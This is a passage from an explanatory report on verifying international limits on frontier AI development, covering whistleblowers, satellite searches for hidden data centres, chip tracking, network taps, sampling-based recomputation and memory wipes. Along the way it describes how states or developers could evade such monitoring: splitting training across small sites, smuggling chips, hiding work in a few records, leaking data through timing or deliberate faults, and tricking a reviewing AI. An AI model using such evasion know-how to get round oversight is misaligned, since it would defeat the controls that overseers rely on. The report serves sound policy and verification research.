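Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence services would be the most effective ways to find secret projects, and governments could use both without inventing anything. The US securities regulator already rewards whistleblowers with 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Exposing a secret state project would mean informing on one's own government rather than a company, so Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

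Scher favours automated checks for declared organisations. An AI could read a company's code and tell foreign inspectors only whether it broke the rules. The inspectors would still need to know that the company had submitted all its code, and that the reviewing AI was competent and had not been tricked. Scher also considers it especially useful to check large training runs for unfamiliar methods. This would keep a secret team from scaling up its discoveries on a monitored cluster, though the team could still use a hidden one.

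Other mechanisms would considerably reduce researchers' privacy and freedom. Researchers might have to work in secure rooms without their phones, on computers that record their activity. They would submit their plans before starting and their results before publishing, and in the restricted fields they could no longer develop code in public. Scher warns that a government could misuse such powers to repress opponents or suppress legitimate research. The United States already treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret by default, but that subject is far narrower than methods for training general-purpose AI.

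The gain could be large, though. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut worldwide effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to 10% and the rate of improvement fell in proportion, efficiency would rise by about 20% a year instead of sixfold. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would then keep work that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP out of reach for almost 13 years instead of 15 months.

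### When AI does the research

That calculation assumes research depends on people the law can deter. Scher thinks that probably tens of thousands of people at most are relevant to frontier research. That is few enough for inspectors to interview, and an intelligence service might notice if several dozen of them left their jobs and stopped publishing.

AI is making evidence from hiring and informants less informative. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Once AI can do most of the work, a few people with enough chips can run thousands of copies of a model in place of a large staff, which leaves fewer suspicious hires to notice and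 fewer people who might talk.

Automation makes monitoring easier in one respect, because inspectors could record everything an AI system wrote while doing research without the legal and moral objections to recording everything a person writes. But they could monitor only the chips they knew about, and running a model takes relatively few chips. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially if AI becomes good at research before an agreement begins.

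### Making "no dangerous self-improvement" checkable

A treaty could ban "dangerous self-improvement" by AI, but inspectors could not enforce that wording, because governments would disagree about what counted as dangerous or as self-improvement. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn such goals into concrete claims that another country can check. Three possible claims show which parts of the original goal this leaves out.

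Inspectors could check the claim that **no training run at a declared site used more than 10²⁵ FLOP this quarter, including post-training**. At small sites they would only have to count chips, since 500 H100s could not perform that many operations in three months even at peak speed. At larger sites they would need records of each run. The claim does not cover better algorithms or undeclared sites. It also does not cover a series of smaller runs that each improve on the previous model, unless the treaty counts the series as one run.

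**No more than a tenth of the company's computing went into making AI more capable.** Anthropic has proposed publishing how it divides its computing, which would be a start. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a definition meant to hold up even if companies relabel their work. Under it, doubtful cases count as capabilities work and some safety and product work is exempt, though they accept that the boundary is too fuzzy to classify all work correctly. They also treat work that needs little computing as negligible, which is hard to reconcile with Barnett's finding about innovations that took fewer than eight chips. If a company's computing quadruples in a year, the amount it may spend on capabilities work does too, so the rule would also need an absolute limit.

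**A rule could bar new models from working on AI research until outside evaluators have tested them for 30 days.** Amodei has suggested such a waiting period without specifying its length. Inspectors could compare the date training ended with the date of the first research task in the company's logs. The rule would not cover older models that are already good at research, or frequent small updates that the company does not call a new model. It also doesn't specify what happens if the evaluators find a problem.

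A foreign government would also have to trust the evaluators. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic gave METR, an independent testing organisation, extensive access to evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

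## Can hidden computing capacity be found?

Inspectors could count every chip in a country's declared data centres and still miss a forbidden training run in an undeclared building. Arms control specialists call this the problem of completeness, because a declaration can be accurate in what it lists but leave something out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the search for undeclared computing as a separate goal from checking declared computing. That search covers hidden data centres and large, scattered collections of chips.

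Koopmanschap and Barten say an authority has three tasks: keep the chips it already monitors within the rules, bring newly made chips under monitoring, and find existing chips that are unmonitored. They judge the last task the most likely to fail. Inspectors with access to a building can measure what each chip does, and can cut the power if they are still in doubt. New chips come from a handful of factories. But a hidden site could be almost anywhere, and the smaller it is, the harder it is to tell from ordinary buildings. If the search fails, the authority monitors only the computing that states choose to disclose. Yet the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared concentrate on chips already under monitoring.

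### Owners are easier to find than buildings

Most of the public figures come from Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them, but had traced only roughly 3 million (about 15%) to specific buildings.

The two figures differ because they come from different evidence. Epoch AI works out ownership from chip makers' earnings, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases, which often don't show where the chips went. To find buildings, it searches permits, company documents and satellite images, and it has looked only for large sites. The 15% is therefore what one research group found in public sources, and a government with the owners' records could locate far more. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, say about 99% of AI computing is in large data centres that owners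 could declare.

Public evidence can reveal a lot about a large site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* uses satellite images, regulatory filings and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate that one data centre in Nebraska has computing capacity equivalent to 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 237 megawatts (MW) of power for its computers. Small sites leave fewer traces. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that many sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing capacity.

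The other 4.5 million chips have no named owner. About 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies that Epoch AI groups together, and 3.36 million to everyone else, including small cloud companies, state-backed projects and research laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

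That limit is not very firm. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its total by about a million H100-equivalents, which is about the size of the unexplained remainder. The stock is also growing fast. Epoch AI reports that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs.

### How small a site can satellites reveal?

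A government can photograph a rival's territory from orbit without permission. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that within a year states could use two kinds of satellite to look for hidden data centres. Ordinary images show data centres and power infrastructure under construction. Infrared images can pick out buildings whose temperature barely changes during the day because the chips inside run constantly. Neither is likely to show whether a data centre is running AI or something else, so states would usually have to follow up a suspicious image with a visit.

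The best clue is the cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 MW and need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building of that size. At 1 MW, the equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and at 0.1 MW the site looks like any other commercial building from the outside. They conclude that sites above 10 MW can be reliably detected by satellite if nobody is deliberately hiding them.

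The evidence for that figure is a small test by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are weak evidence about small sites in general, since a method that finds half of them would still miss four in a row one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis, and that more effort or secret intelligence methods might reveal smaller sites. The perfect score above 10 MW also needs caution, because analysts searching a whole country would have to rule out a great many factories and warehouses.

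They are less confident about finding sites that a state hides on purpose. They think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide, but can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000.

Electricity records are another source of evidence, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines do too. The US government has identified 137 such mines, some as large as 500 MW. Inspectors would also have many more sites to check if they looked for smaller data centres. A 2023 estimate found between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors would need the electricity company's help to see the records, and a cheating government could refuse to allow it. Sensors that detect vibration or noise work only near a building, so inspectors would have to suspect it already.

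### What a missed site could do

An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. Suppose it achieves 40% of that, which is slower than the earlier examples assumed. Ten thousand of them then perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and the time they need to reach 10²⁵ FLOP is

10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 29 days. They reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three. The same calculation for other sizes shows which limits a site could break before satellites were likely to reveal it:

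| H100s at the site | Power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | Would satellites reveal it, if nobody hid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9.5 months | 7.9 years | 790 years | No |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years | Probably not |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2.9 days | 29 days | 7.9 years | Mostly |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 9.5 months | Yes |

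Small hidden sites pose little threat to a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, since even 10,000 chips would need almost eight years to break it. But 1,000 chips could break a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, inside a building that satellites would probably miss. Negotiators may want a low limit so that it will last as algorithms improve, but lower limits are harder to check.

More efficient chips will make hidden computing capacity harder to find, even if satellites can always reveal a 10 MW site. Google's Omaha data centre now has about 8,400 H100-equivalents for every 10 MW. Epoch AI projects that in the third quarter of 2028 it will have 904,000 on 395 MW, or about 23,000 for every 10 MW. A site just under 10 MW would then hold almost three times as much computing capacity as it would today.

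### Following the chips from the factory

An authority could avoid much of this searching if it knew where every chip went. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, partly because many data centres do not train AI and partly because so few companies make the chips. Packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, is another bottleneck, alongside the production of lithography machines, memory and advanced chips mentioned earlier. TSMC dominates the kind of packaging that frontier chips need, and no alternative exists at a comparable scale.

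Koopmanschap and Barten would have the authority track each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored building. The authority would normally refuse transfers to anyone outside the agreement, and would halt production at any factory whose output it could not track. They think this would be enough because nobody can currently build a secret factory that can make frontier chips. In the worst case, governments could stop production altogether.

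If tracking worked, the authority would have to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began, since the hidden stock could not grow afterwards. But tracking would not cover the roughly 20 million chips that companies have already bought, some of which got past one set of controls.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for almost 300,000, many of them in cases that no court has decided yet. The estimate depends heavily on how much diversion goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that authorities and journalists detect a quarter of it, but considers 10% to 80% plausible.

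At the central estimate, smuggled chips could fill 66 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. Hidden chips are harder to find under export controls than they would be under a treaty, because the destination country has no duty to enforce the controls. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China. A treaty would oblige China to stop the trade and help trace the buyers, though American officials would still have to judge whether it was doing so honestly.

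Trade records can reveal some chip smuggling after it happens. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Licensed sales are easier to follow because they leave a record of the buyer. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that an American rule of January 2026 could allow exports of up to a million chips to China, though Washington tightened access again in November.

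Chinese factories add much less for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. With only Chinese memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But Chinese memory production should rise by 2030, and control over foreign suppliers would then limit China less. The authority would need inspectors inside Chinese chip factories, and China would want the same access to factories in Taiwan and the United States.

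### Training spread over many sites

MIRI warns that if an authority monitors only large data centres, cheats have a reason to split a training run among small ones. Ten sites of 1,000 H100s could do the work of one site of 10,000 if the connections between them did not slow the run down. In early 2025, the newsletter Import AI described an improved Google DeepMind method for training a model on distant computers, and a possible future in which models grow "below the waterline" of official monitoring. The researchers had tested the method on a one-billion-parameter model, far smaller than frontier models, and wrote that they still had to study how to scale it.

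Further progress would weaken rules on buildings more than rules on chips. An authority that had tracked all 10,000 chips from the factory would know they were missing, wherever their owner had put them.

Dividing the run also gives investigators more chances to find it. Each site needs its own building, power supply and staff, and finding one could expose the whole project. If investigators had an independent 10% chance of finding each of ten sites, they would have a 65% chance of finding at least one.

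### What spies and insiders could add

Governments can collect evidence that public researchers can't. Nusca (2025), in *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments*, reported that American authorities had secretly followed AI chip shipments to see whether they ended up in China. According to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, people in the supply chain knew of trackers in server shipments from makers such as Dell and Super Micro. American investigators have used location trackers for decades on other restricted goods, such as aircraft parts.

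Outsiders can't tell how much the US government secretly knows about China's computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* could only "hope" that the government had a credible private estimate. It argues that Washington can't know how China uses that power without something like a rule that makes suppliers identify their customers. Hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips also appear to have reached China while American agencies were looking for them, so the government's knowledge may be incomplete.

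Baker and colleagues rely more on people than on satellite images, which they class as a less robust supplement. They count whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, and think any of them might reveal a hidden data centre. How well a whistleblower programme works depends on how many people know about the data centre and how loyal they are.

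A secret project has to evade all of these methods to stay hidden. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on LessWrong, argues that defenders can combine several imperfect methods until cheating is no longer worth the risk. If five independent methods each had a 20% chance of exposing a project, together they would have a 67% chance, about twice what deterrence required in the earlier numerical example.

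In practice, the methods are not fully independent. A small site has little cooling equipment, draws little power and employs few people, so several methods are less likely to find it. Combining methods would improve the odds of detection most for medium-sized and large sites, where each method already has some chance of success. Investigators would also need the right to enter undeclared sites, since a satellite image or an informant's story would rarely be enough to prove a violation.

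### How much hidden computing would matter?

Plan A relies on the argument that an authority does not have to find every chip if the ones it misses can do little harm. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote parts of the plan, says the AI Futures Project expects the United States and China to find 98.5% of existing chips, partly through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The project estimates that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

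The project's own figures are uncertain. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes its estimate that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That 80% range equals about 20,000 to 280,000 of the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted. The post says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects.

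Whether that many chips would matter depends on what the declared projects are allowed to do. Under Plan A, they would eventually resume their progress with vastly more computing power, so a secret project would struggle to overtake them. Under a long halt, a secret project would only have to pass the level they had reached when they stopped.

So many chips would also make a strict limit easy to break. At the speed assumed above, 20,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose in about 35 hours. With 280,000, a secret project would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in ten days. Catching up with the leading companies would take much longer, because developing a frontier model also takes many experiments. But a search that is good enough for Plan A might still be too weak to enforce a halt.

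Both estimates also depend on when the hiding begins. A government that foresaw an agreement several years in advance could divert chips for much longer than the one year that the AI Futures Project assumes. Other governments could reduce that risk by keeping reliable records of chip sales now, so that investigators don't have to reconstruct them after the agreement is signed.

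## Can inspectors tell what a known data centre is computing?

Inspectors who have found a data centre and counted its chips still have to find out what the chips are doing. From outside, a cluster that is answering customers' questions can look much like one that is training a forbidden model. Inspectors could usually tell the difference by reading the code and data, but those are what the owner most wants to keep secret.

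A verification scheme has to confirm a claim about a computation without exposing what went into it. If the owner claims that a cluster runs only an approved model, for example, a rival country would have to check this without learning the model's weights, the company's methods or what customers typed, and with equipment that at least one side distrusts. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, assumes the worst case, in which each government colludes with all its own companies, one side wants to cheat and the other wants to steal the model.

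Neither side could safely rely on a chip that the other had made, and examining it would not help much. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by altering the impurities in its silicon. This leaves the layout unchanged and is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Cankaya adds that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

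### One check, from declaration to verdict

Suppose an American company declares that a group of a few hundred chips only answers customers with an approved model, and Chinese inspectors want to confirm it. Cankaya's design, which nobody has yet built as a whole, would work roughly like this:

1. The company isolates the chips so that data can enter and leave only through a few monitored cables. It keeps a log of what it says the chips did, for instance that a certain stretch of traffic was the answer to a certain request.
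2. Inspectors fit network taps, devices that copy everything passing through those cables.
3. Each tap converts the traffic, batch by batch, into hashes. A hash is a short code computed from data. Nobody can work back from the code to the data, and changing even one bit of the data produces a different code. Only the hashes leave the building. The company keeps the data but can no longer alter it unnoticed, so cryptographers say it has committed to the data.
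4. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the company must produce the data behind them. If the data is missing or doesn't match, the company has failed the check.
5. Computers in a sealed room at the data centre run the approved model again on the recorded inputs and compare the results with the recorded outputs.
6. Only a brief verdict leaves the room.
7. The inspectors account for the chips' remaining time and memory, so that idle hardware can't do undeclared work.

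The fifth step needs computers whose results both countries can trust. The countries could vet a facility together, but Cankaya considers mutual trust in chips "borderline impossible" between rivals. The sealed room would instead contain at least three small clusters. Each country would trust one, and a third party would trust another. All the clusters would receive the same data, and a verdict would leave the room only if their results matched.

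The same distrust applies to the taps, which handle the company's secrets on the inspectors' behalf. A glass splitter would give the company a copy of everything a tap sends out. The company could then recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap was sending nothing else. Both sides would need to trust only the splitters and similar parts, which contain no computing logic and are simple enough to inspect. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a gateway that would also remove messages hidden in the timing of signals or in the traffic's addressing information. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

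Checking a training run is harder than checking a model that serves customers. Customers' questions and the model's answers contain little data, but chips that train a model together constantly exchange enormous amounts. Inspectors would have to put the whole training cluster inside one monitored boundary or tap its fastest internal cables. It is still unclear whether simple optical splitters work reliably at those speeds.

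### How many samples are enough?

If a share f of the records involves a violation, and inspectors recompute n records chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one violation is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of records show a violation and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. That chance is nearly the same for a billion records as for a million. In the earlier example, a 32% chance of timely detection was enough to deter cheating, and 39 samples would provide that.

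Real inspections would do worse:

| Situation | Chance of detection with 300 samples |
|---|---|
| 1% of records violate the rule, and every check works | 95% |
| Inspectors act only if they find at least two violations | 80% |
| Recomputation recognises only half of the violations | 78% |
| 0.1% of records violate the rule | 26% |
| The cheat packs its forbidden work into 0.01% of records | 3% |

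In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, even a violating share of 1% could mean 1,000 chips, which could pass Scher and colleagues' 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about a month. A 95% chance of detecting a share of 0.1% would take about 3,000 samples, which should be manageable if machines do the checking. The last row of the table shows a harder problem, because a few records can hide a lot of computing. Inspectors would have to sample records in proportion to the computing each one used, so they would need a reliable way to measure it.

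Inspectors might want to ignore a single mismatch because honest records can also produce one. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Two chips running the same model may therefore produce slightly different answers. If rounding or some other fault caused a mismatch in one honest record in 1,000, an audit of 300 honest records would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm.

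*DiFR* (2025) describes a statistical test in which the verifier reruns the model and measures how far the results differ from the recorded ones. The verifier then judges whether harmless rounding could explain the difference, or whether the provider probably used another model, lower precision or different settings. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies a similar tolerance to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. It divides the work into blocks so that a customer can rerun one without repeating the whole job. But a customer checking a supplier faces a much weaker opponent than an inspector checking a state. A wide tolerance also lets a cheat make small deliberate changes undetected, perhaps to smuggle data out in the model's answers.

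Inspectors could not tell from a failed check alone whether the cause was cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray. Cankaya warns that an agreement will collapse if governments treat every fault as a violation, but that cheating becomes safer if they accept every excuse. Both sides would have to agree beforehand how much more the company must disclose after each kind of mismatch. They would also need to limit how many faults the inspectors' equipment may cause, since a device could be designed to leak information through deliberate faults.

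The sampling formula also assumes that the records are complete. Inspectors cannot find unrecorded work by sampling the records, however many samples they take.

### Accounting for idle chips

Inspectors can look for undeclared work by comparing the computing that the declared jobs needed with the total the chips could have done. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. The main difficulty is knowing how long a job should take. An operator who reports ten hours for a job that needs nine gains an hour on every chip for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues list estimating a job's best possible efficiency as one of the unsolved problems.

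*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) analyses how much an inspector could learn from a power meter that nobody can tamper with. Even with such a meter, the amount of computing behind a given reading is uncertain, because the operator still controls the clock speed, the number format, the idle settings and even the values that the chips multiply. The meter alone also cannot confirm that the declared job ran at all, so inspectors would still need recomputation or something like it.

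In a large data centre, even a small percentage error can hide a lot of computing. If inspectors' estimates based on power use were consistently 10% too low, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could conceal the work of 10,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month.

Researchers have also tried to identify what kind of work chips are doing from their power use and other signals. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model in cooperative cloud environments, but no one had systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. As of April, Ansari had also found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for training. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip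 during training, inference and other work, including training hidden inside a declared customer service. This is a more realistic test, because inspectors would need to catch hidden training, but it covered a single chip and a large cluster has many thousands.

Inspectors could also make the operator wipe the machines periodically, because a secret training run has to store its half-finished model somewhere. They would have the operator fill the memory with data generated from a random key, and would then demand pieces of it at short notice. A machine that had kept something else in that space could not produce those pieces in time.

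samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, reports experiments at the hardware firm Amodo Design. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, the program wiped more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of working memory, as well as an attached drive. Measurements on H200 hardware suggest that wiping one tray of a newer Nvidia system would take about 43 minutes. With its disks included, the job could take more than 24 hours, because the test drive slowed sharply after its first few gigabytes. Inspectors could avoid most of the delay by keeping disks outside the monitored machines, although that would mean rearranging the data centre.

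Inspectors could also make training impractical without looking at any of the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests letting groups of, say, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but only slowly with the outside. A connection of 10 megabytes per second can carry a lot of text, but it would take about 28 hours to send one full update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each. This limit reveals very little about the work and needs only minor changes to existing technology. Its weakness is that developers are learning to train models with much less communication.

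### Could the chips report on themselves?

Early proposals relied more on the chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that software built into each AI chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights. The developer would keep a transcript of the training run detailed enough to show how the run had produced those weights. Inspectors would collect snapshots from a sample of chips and check that the transcript accounted for them. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up an unmonitored stock.

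The transcript builds on an earlier idea called proof-of-learning. A developer records the weights at intervals, along with the data used in between, and a verifier reruns some of the intervals, which takes much less computation than repeating the whole run. Shavit left designing a provably secure and efficient version to later work, and the problem is still open. Baker and colleagues say researchers need tests that can spot code and data built to pass a partial rerun dishonestly.

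Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and operators can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari reports an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop secure counters, which would then take another four years to become widespread enough. If the firms had begun in April 2026, the counters would have reached that point in late 2031 at the earliest and possibly in 2034. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps are quicker to introduce because inspectors can add them to existing data centres.

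Confidential computing is closer to ordinary use. It isolates a program so that even the machine's owner can't read or change it, and the chip signs a statement identifying the program. A company could use it to prove, without revealing the weights, that it had loaded an approved model. Ansari found that the versions for AI chips did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, whereas frontier training uses hundreds or thousands. Researchers have also repeatedly broken Intel's version for ordinary processors.

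Even flawless confidential computing would leave a political problem. The H100's signature depends on secret keys put into the chip during manufacture. China would have to believe that neither Nvidia nor the US government could use such keys to forge a report about an American data centre. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial suppliers to resist their own governments.

A zero-knowledge proof would give inspectors a purely mathematical guarantee, so they would not have to trust the hardware. It lets a company show that a computation ran as claimed without revealing anything else about it. Dong, the Tsinghua scholar, writes that modern cryptography can already give outsiders such proofs. In 2023, Shavit judged them too inefficient for large training runs, and Cankaya would adopt them only once they become practical.

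### Six layers and four pessimistic assumptions

Baker and colleagues conclude that states should not depend on any single method, and propose six layers of verification. Three are the human sources that could also reveal hidden sites, such as whistleblowers and spies. The other three are technical: security features inside the chips, network taps, and analogue sensors such as power meters. They think each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance without the others, so anyone cheating would have to fool all six.

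According to the paper, states could probably get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, whereas the human layers need less preparation. The technical layers may also share weaknesses. Taps and power meters both rely on secure computers to rerun or analyse the work, so a cheat who could deceive those computers might defeat both layers at once.

Harack and his co-authors tested whether verification could work under four pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers could train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms would quickly make a given amount of computing more powerful. They also assumed that militaries and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too.

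They concluded that in 2025 states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. States would have to install purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and build the jointly verified data centre mentioned earlier. Even then, they could verify compliance with rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent.

The conclusion about data centres is more optimistic than it first appears, because its assumptions already allow for several of the usual objections. But none of the four assumptions covers chips that inspectors never find. The forecast also depends on the effort being made, and the field is still very small.

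### What has anyone built?

Ansari sorted 20 hardware-related mechanisms by readiness and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Cloud companies can already monitor billing records and refuse service to a customer, and inspectors can visit a building. Secure operation counters and proofs of training still need research. The ratings reflect the most advanced publicly known version of each mechanism, so secret government work could be further along.

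Two pilots use different methods to try to close the gap. Amodo Design is building a recomputation system that combines network taps with the DiFR test on a rack of H200s, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The startup Lucid Computing relies more on signed reports from secure hardware, and its system never stores the full network traffic. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project on two servers with 16 H100s in total. The project will test claims about where the chips are, how the operator is using them and which model is loaded on them.

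Neither company has reported results from a complete system. Lucid's plan is still useful because a government-funded institute will try to break the equipment. The institute hosts the servers and designs the attacks without showing them to Lucid in advance, and the results will be published even if the system fails. The plan's targets include estimating the amount of computing from power use to within 10%, which the earlier calculation suggests is too loose for a very large cluster. Lucid says the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

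Lucid also summarises Amodo's assessment of the field. The algorithms have progressed well, but Amodo rates the security of recomputation servers, the reporting of results, the installation of taps and physical security as "not on track". Attempts to break recomputation systems had not started. The evidence so far falls into three groups:

| Stage | Methods |
|---|---|
| Demonstrated, though not against a determined state | Visiting sites and counting chips; tapping ordinary commercial networks, such as a stock exchange's; recognising AI training in a cooperative cloud |
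| Prototyped or tested on a small scale | Wiping memory; comparing rerun results within a tolerance; confidential computing on single AI chips; detailed measurements of a chip's current |
| Only designed | Gateways and sealed rooms that work without mutual trust; secure operation counters in AI chips; a data centre that both sides have verified |

### Sending people instead

Governments that needed an agreement soon could send inspectors into the buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the vast majority of the methods it describes need years of research, but that many agreements could be verified even at short notice because physical access can often replace missing technology. Resident inspectors could watch the doors, count the chips and check which cables connect them. If the company briefly let them see its code, they could match power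 readings to known jobs and use those matches to interpret later readings.

Giving inspectors access harms the inspected country in ways that the technology is meant to prevent, though supporters of a treaty can still reasonably conclude that immature technology is no excuse for refusing one. A resident inspector who reads code may learn a valuable training method, which, unlike a file of model weights, can be short enough to remember. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that states will reject the most intrusive inspections. Ansari also notes that visits are labour-intensive and don't provide continuous monitoring.

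Better technology would still require inspectors. Cankaya's design needs constant supervision of everyone who enters the data centre and everything they touch, sensors for suspicious radio signals and sounds, and random laboratory tests of the equipment. These inspectors would look at doors and cables, and only the sealed room would handle code and customer data. A country might therefore accept them even if it would refuse inspectors who examined its code and customer data.

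An agreement could begin with intrusive inspections of a few sites and replace them as better tools became available. Each side would then have a reason to pay for research into those tools, because success would end foreign inspectors' access to its code. But the early inspections would expose the most valuable secrets when mistrust was greatest.

### Developing the tools together

IFP wants its proposed consortium to start by giving researchers hardware, since a single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million. The consortium would then hold a contest in which each team receives a small cluster and makes mock agreements with the others. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that a rival had broken one. The contest would produce evidence of how well verification methods hold up against people trying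 to beat them, which is what the field most lacks.

The larger goal is a fully verifiable data centre that runs frontier workloads at an acceptable cost, which IFP expects to take several pilots. It also recommends research programmes at the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It cites Project Vela, through which the United States developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests.

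A working system in an American data centre would show that verification is possible, but China would have little reason to trust equipment that only Americans had designed and tested. Shih and colleagues, a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, discuss how the two countries could develop methods that both trust. They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They say that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research, testing and discussion with authorities and companies, and they do not claim that the tools are ready.

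IFP wants American intelligence agencies to attack the pilot data centre, since they are among the people most likely to find its flaws. This is a problem for joint work, because an agency that discovers how to fool a tap has a reason to keep the method for its own use. Cankaya notes that either side could practise attacks in secret on copies of the equipment. Paying outsiders to find faults, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest, would reduce the advantage of keeping a method secret, and both countries could send their own attackers. The two countries would still have to agree on who repairs the flaws, and each would have to check that the other installs the repaired equipment.

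## How would an off-switch work, and why would states distrust it?

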